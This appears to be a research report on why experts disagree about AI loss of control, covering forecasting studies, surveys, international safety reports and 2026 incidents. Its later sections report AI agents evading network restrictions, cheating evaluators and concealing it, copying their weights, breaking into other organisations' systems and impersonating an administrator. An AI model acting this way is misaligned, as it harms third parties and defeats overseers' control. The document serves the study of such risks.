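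Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being. Over a thousand years, the two groups' estimates came much closer:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

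The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median. The two groups reached similar totals partly because the list included milder outcomes, so the totals do not show that the groups agree about extinction and differ only over its date. The sceptics' median was higher for the chance of a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI by 2100, at 4% against 2%. But for the chance of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, the concerned group's median was 12% and the sceptics' was 0.02%, a 600-fold difference.

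That difference comes largely from a dispute about goals. Many concerned participants relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. On that view, a system could destroy humanity without hostility, simply because people were in its way. The sceptics agreed that this was possible but saw no convincing argument that it was likely, and some thought that deception and violence would usually hurt an AI system's goals more than help them.

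### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

Most superforecasters do not build AI systems. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field looked for the sources of disagreement among people who do. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows six of the statements, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each profession. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

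| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
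| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field concludes that AI experts hold one of two worldviews. Experts who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, users can switch it off, and others exaggerate the risks. Experts who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect it to try to preserve itself and want researchers to take catastrophe seriously.

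But Field drew the clusters from correlations between answers, some as weak as 0.25, so many people could hold a mixture of views. 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The safety researchers differed from the others much more about the off switch than about whether AI would develop a drive to preserve itself. The professions may therefore disagree less about how an advanced system would behave than about whether people could stop it.

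Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, or ten people at most. Their averages in the table are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. The survey therefore used a few people, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded it, to represent the whole profession.

### Whether the sceptics have heard the arguments

Field also asked how well respondents knew four ideas from AI safety research: instrumental convergence, the alignment problem, scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed).

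| Idea | Knew it well or fairly well | Knew a little | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 19% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 16% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 15% | 77% |

Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That is the share who knew it well or fairly well, which is consistent with 63% knowing little or nothing about it.

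Respondents who knew less about AI safety concepts also tended to be less worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, reading that research would resolve much of the dispute.

Familiarity may be an effect of concern rather than a cause, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. The survey by Grace and colleagues had the same problem. The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. A handful of safety researchers who know the vocabulary and worry a great deal could produce much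 of that correlation.

A respondent can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the sample expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, which is a large part of instrumental convergence, though most of them barely knew the term. Also, 41% of these experts were unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning, but few people would take that as proof that they misunderstand the field.

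Field tested the effect of information more directly by giving each respondent one of four short texts. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the results were not strong enough to show that the texts had any effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration received far more information, through a long reading list, question sessions with specialists and weeks of argument, and their median estimate moved by 0.02 percentage points. They were mostly superforecasters whom the organisers had picked for their low estimates, so an ordinary machine learning researcher might be easier to persuade. But unfamiliarity with the arguments cannot fully explain the disagreement, because some people who know them well still reject them.

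### Whose forecasts have held up

One way to choose between two groups that cannot persuade each other is to check which has been right so far. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. On AI, both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters did worse. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the result that actually occurred:

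| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, although the experts did better on AI. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the real price was $7.50. The experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected technology in general to advance quickly. Their better AI forecasts therefore don't settle the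 argument in favour of the worried side, even though most of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. This is weak evidence, because the test had only 38 questions covering about three years, and many had nothing to do with AI. But it means that nobody can yet use the tournament's scores to decide whose estimate of extinction risk deserves more trust.

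At a more basic level, being right about progress does not make someone right about catastrophe. The risk by 2100 is roughly the chance that powerful AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration put the chance of arrival at 90% and the overall risk at 0.12%, which implies about a 0.13% chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives. Even if its arrival became certain, the sceptic's overall risk estimate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. For the concerned group, the same calculation gives about a 23% chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives. Almost all of the gap between the groups comes from this difference in what they expect after arrival, which a test of mathematics or reading does not measure.

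The sceptics thought most of the danger lay after 2100, partly because they expected AI to take a long time to gain power. If AI is developing decades faster than they expected, some of that danger should move into this century, and they should raise their estimates of the risk by 2100. How much depends on why they expected a delay. Benchmark results undermine the belief that capable software would take a long time to build, but they provide much less evidence about robots or about how quickly companies and governments will hand over control.

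### Missing information and different assumptions

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. He showed that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions, and who have common knowledge of each other's estimates and rationality, must arrive at the same estimate. They do not need to exchange all their evidence, because each person's estimate is a sign of what that person knows. Real people never fully meet these conditions. But the participants in the adversarial collaboration knew each other's estimates and still remained about 20 points apart, so a lack of shared information cannot fully explain the gap. They must have started from different assumptions or distrusted each other's reasoning, and there are signs of both.

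Some of the dispute seems to come from missing information. Nobody knew in 2023 how soon robots would catch up with software, or whether AI systems would learn to copy themselves and evade shutdown. Nearly all the sceptics and many of the concerned participants agreed that a METR report that AI systems could do this would be a bad sign, so METR's findings could bring the two groups closer together. Some disagreement may also disappear if machine learning researchers who are barely familiar with the arguments about AI safety read them.

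A larger part of the disagreement seems to come from what each side assumes will happen by default. One concerned participant described the difference as a choice between assuming success and assuming failure. If four things must go wrong before humanity dies out, each with a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. If instead three things must go right for humanity to survive, each with a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, which leaves a risk of 27%. These results are close to the medians of the two groups, though none of the individual probabilities looks outlandish, and the arithmetic cannot show which chain describes the real situation.

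The two groups drew on different comparisons from the past. The sceptics reasoned from the usually slow pace of technological and social change, and from earlier warnings of disasters that never happened. The concerned participants reasoned from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside something smarter than itself.

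New evidence can weaken assumptions like these only if people interpret it in the same way, and often they do not. Rosenberg and colleagues asked 22 participants whether catastrophe would be more or less likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

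## International scientific assessments: how they record disagreement about loss of control

Surveys and forecasting studies collect opinions, but the European Commission's test for precaution calls for scientists to evaluate the evidence. Two international groups have attempted this for AI. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The United Nations (UN) General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, and the panel published its first findings in July 2026.

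### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Yoshua Bengio, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, chairs the Safety Report. The interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in May 2024. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the second in February 2026.

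The International AI Safety Report summarises existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. It contains no new experiments and makes no policy recommendations. A team of more than 30 wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. Senior academics, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations then reviewed a combined draft. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and the writing team decided what to do with it.

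The interim edition nevertheless mentions precaution in its conclusion. Bengio's team wrote that because AI will probably affect society profoundly and may keep improving quickly, the precautionary principle makes it urgent to "broker consensus" and to spend money and effort on studying and reducing the risks. These are mild measures, close to the research programmes on the European Commission's list. The conclusion also treats expert disagreement as a problem for governments to work on now rather than a reason to wait.

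People on opposite sides of the debate have contributed. Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan are senior advisers to both full editions, and Sayash Kapoor belongs to the writing group. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Contributors do not have to agree with the whole text. According to the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent even Bengio's views.

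Members of the advisory panel could add objections at the back of the interim edition, but only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's representative, did so. Seoighe found the tone "excessively negative" and feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did. Seoighe also asked for more on social effects and human rights, but recorded no objection about the likelihood of loss of control. The full editions have no section for objections, so readers cannot tell whether any panel member objected.

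### Three camps become two

All three editions describe experts as divided over loss of control, but the description changes.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What experts think of loss of control | Implausible; likely; or low-likelihood but severe enough to consider | Implausible; likely; or of modest likelihood but severe enough to warrant attention | Implausible; or likely enough to merit attention because it could be so severe |
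| Why they disagree, or why the dispute is hard to settle | No agreed method for assessing the likelihood | Mixed evidence about what AI will be able to do and whether it would use those abilities against people | Different views of future capabilities, behaviour and deployment |
| Systems at the time | No significant risk | Not capable enough to pose the risk | Early signs of the capabilities, but not at the necessary level |

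Experts did not necessarily move closer together when the three camps became two. The wider camp in the 2026 edition could include both someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 70%, as long as both think it deserves attention. That edition has no separate category for people who consider loss of control likely, but Bengio and colleagues give no evidence that there are fewer of them. The change from "low" to "modest" likelihood between 2024 and 2025 is just as hard to interpret.

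The definition of loss of control also changed. In 2024 it meant that society could no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI systems. By 2026 it meant that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition mostly discusses the next several years, whereas the 2026 edition sets no time limit when it describes the camps of experts. Both full editions concentrate on "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight. They say much less about "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they stop supervising the systems. An expert who worried only about passive loss of control could call the active kind implausible and still expect humanity to lose control.

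None of the editions gives a probability of loss of control or counts the experts on each side, so "some experts" could mean a tenth of the field or most of it. Bengio and colleagues cite the surveys by Field and by Grace and colleagues as evidence that experts disagree. Readers who want to know how large the disagreement is therefore have to consult those surveys, which have low response rates and inconsistent answers.

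Several hundred AI researchers and developers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which is the closest thing to a head count. Bengio's team noted in 2024 that the statement did not explicitly mention loss of control, but in 2025 listed loss of control among the concerns that had led people to sign it. Either way, the signatures do not show how many researchers would have refused to sign.

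There is a case for not reporting how many experts hold each view. The 2024 team wrote that expert opinion can offer guidance where research is thin but cannot replace it, and a count might lead readers to treat the question as a vote. But this approach gives similar space to opposing views without showing how common or well supported each one is. A report on smoking written this way in the late 1950s would have been accurate but would not have shown how weak the doubters' case was.

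### Who is behind "plausible" and "implausible"

The 2026 edition gives references for both views of the worst outcome, human extinction. For the view that it is plausible, Bengio and colleagues cite six works:

- *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton and many others
- a journal article by Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh on what could cause human extinction and how likely it is
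- a report on extinction risk from AI by the RAND Corporation, a think tank
- a classification of the large-scale risks of AI by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell
- an article by Lavazza and Vilaça in a philosophy journal on what the threat of extinction can teach
- an argument by Dung, in the journal *AI & Society*, that AI could disempower humanity in the near term

For the view that it is implausible, they cite four:

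- an analysis by Westerstrand and colleagues of how people talk about existential risk, which treats the subject as a case of AI hype
- an article by Jecker and colleagues in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* questioning the idea of existential risk
- a survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy of scepticism about AI risk
- a philosophical analysis by Swoboda and colleagues of popular arguments against existential risk from AI

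The references on both sides are arguments, reviews and classifications, not experiments, so none contains a measurement that could settle the matter. Several come from people who worked on the Safety Report. Bengio and Hinton helped write the *Science* paper, Russell is a senior adviser to the report, and Carina Prunkl, one of Swoboda's co-authors, is a lead writer.

Bengio and colleagues describe sceptics as arguing that AI systems will never develop the capabilities needed for loss of control, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The four references cited for this position are a rather poor match, because the claims are technical and the references are mostly works of ethics, philosophy and social science. Two of the four are about sceptics' arguments, and discussing an argument does not imply agreeing with it.

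More technical researchers are sceptical than a reader might conclude from the list. Most respondents to Field's survey had written machine learning papers, and 37% of respondents expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own. Researchers who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to write a paper about it, so a review of published work will probably miss many of them.

### Three questions that divide the experts

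Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three conditions that must all hold for loss of control to occur: AI systems have the necessary abilities, they tend to use those abilities against people, and people deploy them where they can do so.

To escape human control, an AI system would have to hide its behaviour from its overseers, carry out long plans in the real world and defeat attempts to stop it. Experts disagree about exactly which abilities this would require and how strong they would have to be.

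By February 2026, researchers had seen crude versions of some behaviours that could contribute to loss of control in laboratories. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In one study, a model copied what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and they often lost track of longer tasks. The length of the tasks they could complete had, however, doubled about every seven months since 2019. Sceptics who cite the failures and worried researchers who cite the trend are both describing the evidence correctly.

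**Propensity.** A system able to escape control might never try. It could try because somebody told it to, or because it was misaligned, meaning that it tended to act against the intentions of its developers or users. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned to reach that place rather than to collect the coin.

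The evidence on whether such problems will grow is mixed. Bengio's team reported in 2025 that more capable systems were, at least in some settings, better at exploiting mistakes in human feedback. But training with human feedback had greatly reduced some kinds of bad behaviour, such as offensive output.

Some researchers rely instead on mathematical versions of instrumental convergence, the argument that divided the two groups in the adversarial collaboration. Some of the main models treat every way of generalising from training as equally likely, which is false because developers influence what a system learns. The models also assume that an AI system has goals, but nobody can yet observe goals directly in general-purpose AI.

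The same AI system is more dangerous in some deployments than in others, depending on how critical the systems around it are, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. An AI agent with access to cloud computing could start new copies of itself, for example, while a customer service chatbot wouldn't have the opportunity. Competition may push companies to grant wider access and spend less on safeguards.

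Two people can agree about one of these questions and still disagree strongly overall. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups expected AI to have similar capabilities by 2100, but they disagreed sharply about whether it would turn against people and somewhat about whether people would use it widely.

Governments also partly control deployment. The interim edition already attributed much of the disagreement about AI risks to different expectations about what steps society would take and how well they would work. An expert might give a low estimate because they expect governments to keep AI agents out of power grids. A minister who cited that estimate as a reason not to act would be removing the safeguard it depended on. The Safety Report does not show how much each question contributes to the disagreement, so readers cannot tell how many of the low estimates depend on safeguards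 like this.

### Agreement about the present

Experts agreed much more about existing AI systems. Bengio and colleagues reported "broad agreement" in 2024 that these systems posed no significant risk of loss of control, and a "broad consensus" in 2025 that they lacked the necessary capabilities. In February 2026, the team again judged that existing systems lacked these capabilities, because loss of control would require a system to combine several abilities over a long period in the real world, and none could.

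That agreement goes out of date quickly. The 2025 team stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note. The model had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio advised readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the team assessed the risks.

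The tests behind the agreement have also become less reliable. By 2026, models regularly detected when they were being tested and had got better at exploiting loopholes in the tests. A poor score on a test of dangerous abilities is less reassuring if the model might do better outside it. In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* said that agents built by leading companies had recently acted dangerously, against instructions.

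Experts also find it easier to agree on what to study than on how dangerous AI is. The 2025 edition reports a broad consensus that it would help to know how fast AI will advance, how models work internally and what level of risk should trigger safeguards. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published the same year by Bengio, Russell and others, presents a consensus about research. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern among the researchers they surveyed.

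### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face an evidence dilemma, a choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for evidence that may arrive too late. Waiting may seem sensible if experts disagree partly because evidence is missing. Bengio's team wrote in 2025 that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the risk if AI suddenly became much more capable.

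In 2026, Bengio and colleagues again included the dangers of both acting early and waiting, but they described the danger of acting early as "entrenching ineffective interventions". This is a stronger objection than the one in the 2025 edition, because agencies and companies may have organised themselves around a useless rule by the time a government tries to repeal it.

On loss of control, the 2025 team claimed more narrowly that waiting until the danger was clear might not leave enough time, at least if AI advanced extremely fast and "deceptive alignment" was common. Deceptive alignment means that a system at first only appears to share its overseers' aims. An expert who expected neither condition could accept the dilemma and still think there was time to wait. A government therefore can't use the dilemma to avoid the dispute among experts, because experts also disagree about how much warning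 there will be.

Companies and governments have been developing two kinds of rules that may ease the problem. Some add safeguards only when new evidence of danger appears, which limits the harm from acting too early but depends on noticing the danger in time. Others require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. This puts the burden of proof on developers, as the Wingspread group wanted, so uncertainty delays the release rather than the safeguards.

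The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites the Safety Report for the evidence dilemma but emphasizes the danger of delay. The panel writes that policymakers need evidence to make decisions, but by the time they have it, "it might be too late". Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes similar wording from the panel's press release. The panel acknowledges that a government acting now would have "insufficient scientific grounding". But its description of the dilemma, unlike the Safety Report's, omits the possibility that early measures will be useless or hard to undo, so a minister who read only the panel's account would mainly see a reason to act quickly.

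### The UN panel and missing guarantees

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document scientific consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy. In its preliminary report, the panel writes that the risk of loss of control "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot manage it adequately. It calls keeping AI agents controllable an unsolved problem and says reliable methods for doing so are underdeveloped. The report does not group experts into camps on loss of control, as the Safety Report does, and does not mention that some experts consider it implausible.

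The panel's list of evidence gaps also leaves out loss of control. The panel offers the list only as examples, but its seven entries include the effects of AI on jobs, the environment and the global supply chain.

Elsewhere, the panel records disagreement in detail. It reports economic forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if machines take over all work. It also gives the median from a large survey of economists and other experts. Survey data on loss of control also exist, though they are imperfect, and the panel could have reported them in the same way.

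The panel is not independent confirmation of the Safety Report, because some of the same people are involved in both. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are members. The panel's silence about the disagreement also doesn't show that the disagreement had ended by July 2026. Its members endorse the text only as a broad consensus, and a short report on topics from farming to child safety has to leave a lot out.

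The panel describes what science cannot guarantee rather than estimating the danger. It writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. Bengio went further in the press release, according to Xinhua, saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

The lack of a guarantee matters a great deal under a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires the developer to demonstrate safety. It matters much less under a weak version, because governments allow many technologies that nobody can guarantee will never cause serious harm. To restrict AI, they would also need some positive reason to think the harm could happen. The violations that the panel cites provide part of that reason, but an AI agent that disobeys an instruction is a long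 way from one that nobody can stop. A sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried researcher who puts it at 25% could both agree that there are no guarantees, which may be why the panel's members could agree on this.

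## Observed AI behaviour in 2026 and whether it narrowed the disagreement

When Bengio and colleagues described experts' disagreement about loss of control in February 2026, they relied mostly on laboratory experiments. By the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. If experts disagreed mainly because nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world, these cases should have narrowed their disagreement.

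### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief the UN's scientific panel published on 21 September, reports that agents got around network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the individual steps. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that there were 1,200 agents and that they handed their work on to two later generations, which ran undetected for weeks.

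On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that the agents had broken into four accounts on four public services in total. The known damage was small. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or software, and that the agents reached only five datasets of customer content, apparently related to cybersecurity tests. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* treats the break-in as an attempt to get the test's answer key.

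### How the UN panel interpreted it

In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Yoshua Bengio says researchers have long warned that loss of control could result from a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". These conditions correspond closely to propensity, capability and deployment, the three factors that the Safety Report says divide experts.

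The three conditions can occur together on a small scale without being strong enough for a catastrophe. An agent needs far less ability to break into a few accounts than to defeat every attempt to stop it. Whether the incident counts as a small loss of control also depends on the definition. The panel uses the term whenever people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an autonomous AI system, and agents that run undetected for weeks come close to that. OpenAI stopped the agents, so they do not meet the Safety Report's definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

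The panel does not estimate the probability of a severe loss of control or say when one might happen. It also declines to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It says that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

This matters for the dispute about precaution because people can easily treat a probability that nobody can estimate as if it were close to zero. A minister who argues that there is no need to act because experts cannot agree on the risk makes this mistake. The panel avoids both this mistake and the opposite one of treating an unknown probability as high.

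An unknown probability does not by itself meet the evidential trigger, but the incident may help to meet it. On Resnik's account, a precedent in a similar case can make a threat plausible even if its probability is unknown. The incident is a precedent for agents evading restrictions and concealing their actions, so critics can no longer dismiss those steps as speculation, but it is not a precedent for the last step, in which people try and fail to regain control.

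The panel's interpretation has critics. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed leading AI companies. The brief's account of events does not depend on the panel alone, because it draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an independent investigation by METR.

### A security failure

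Recorded Future, a cybersecurity company, calls the incident a failure of governance. The agents' techniques were largely familiar from attacks by people, although most of the coverage presented the incident as a breakthrough in AI capabilities. On this reading, OpenAI tested powerful hacking systems behind inadequate barriers and should build better ones. Saxe, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, also thought that better planning could have limited the breach, but admitted not knowing the details of OpenAI's setup. Even the UN panel says that the "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices.

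The security reading explains how the agents got out and points to a cheap remedy. It explains less well why they tried to hide their cheating, because a weak barrier lets an agent misbehave but doesn't give it a reason to. Saxe did not find the reading wholly reassuring, and expected people to look back on the incident as "an inflection point in AI safety".

The incident also undermines some sceptics' argument that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour before it gets out of hand. There is less reason to expect this if a leading AI company neglected basic precautions and its agents ran undetected for weeks. Someone can believe that the incident was an ordinary security failure and still become more worried about how companies will handle more capable agents.

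### The language of rogue AI

Other critics object to how people describe the incidents. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines but obscures important issues. According to the Belgian university VUB, its professor Ann Dooms similarly objected to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's anthropomorphic description of the agents as three successive "AI civilisations" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group.

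The criticism is fair, since words like "sacrifice" suggest motives that nobody has observed. The agents used such language in their messages to one another, but a language model can do that without anything like a person's loyalty. Training that rewards high test scores could lead an agent to cheat without giving it any wish to be free.

However, the worried experts' main argument, instrumental convergence, requires only that a system pursue some objective, such as a high test score, and not that it have humanlike motives. Moody does not dismiss the incidents. In a separate case, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki, and Moody finds it worrying that they impersonated a human administrator.

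Samuel Hammond, as reported by Astral Codex Ten, draws a more useful distinction between an AI system that misbehaves, as in the Hugging Face incident, and a truly rogue one that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Astral Codex Ten asks whether the agents in that incident would have resisted if OpenAI had been about to switch them off and spoil their score. People who disagree about AI catastrophe would answer very differently, and the incident does not show who is right.

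### Misconfiguration or misalignment

Anthropic's own cases produced a similar argument. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the open internet.

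*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic of the company who says Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration was the best explanation and that the incidents were not "evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked back the letter. In its September assessment, it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic, which has full access to the records, has therefore defended both interpretations of the same four cases.

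Incident counts do not settle how prone the models are to misbehaviour, because it can look negligible or routine depending on which figure a writer chooses. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. With internet access deliberately enabled, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%), in ways that affected real people and organisations. The two figures cover different models and different kinds of misbehaviour, and Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident.

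Better behaviour is just as hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer models less aggressive than Mythos 5, but disagreed about whether training had improved or the models had recognised the test and might behave worse outside it. Improved training would be a reason to worry less about future systems, while models recognising the test would be a reason to distrust the results.

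### METR and Anthropic agree for different reasons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's previous rating was "very low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that judgment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

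| Possible reason for thinking the risk low | Anthropic's position | The METR reviewers' position |
|---|---|---|
| The models lack the necessary abilities | They are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly | This is the main reason to agree |
| The models are not severely misaligned | Severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | The report cannot confidently rule out misalignment |
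| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe | They are likely to do so for most kinds of misalignment | This is not the main reason, and monitoring looks weaker than the public evidence suggested |

The difference will matter when the models improve. If a new model were clearly able to act covertly, Anthropic could still argue that it is well aligned and that safeguards would contain it, but the METR reviewers would have lost their main reason for calling the risk low. An official who knew only that both had rated the risk low would not expect them to disagree.

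The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their review was fairly light. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its second review, which covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even with this access, METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence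 that METR found most informative, so other experts cannot use it to settle their own disagreements.

### Whose opinions moved

The large surveys of AI researchers all predate the incidents, so they cannot show whether researchers' views have changed overall. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that a number of researchers and industry leaders have come to think the risk of losing control is urgent enough to justify slowing AI development soon. Cotra attributes this change to both the incidents and an apparent acceleration in AI progress, so it is hard to say how much the incidents contributed.

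People can also come to support a slowdown without raising their estimate of the risk. Dario Amodei, one of the leaders Cotra links to, had already put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10–25%. Someone with that estimate could come to favour a slowdown because the danger seems closer.

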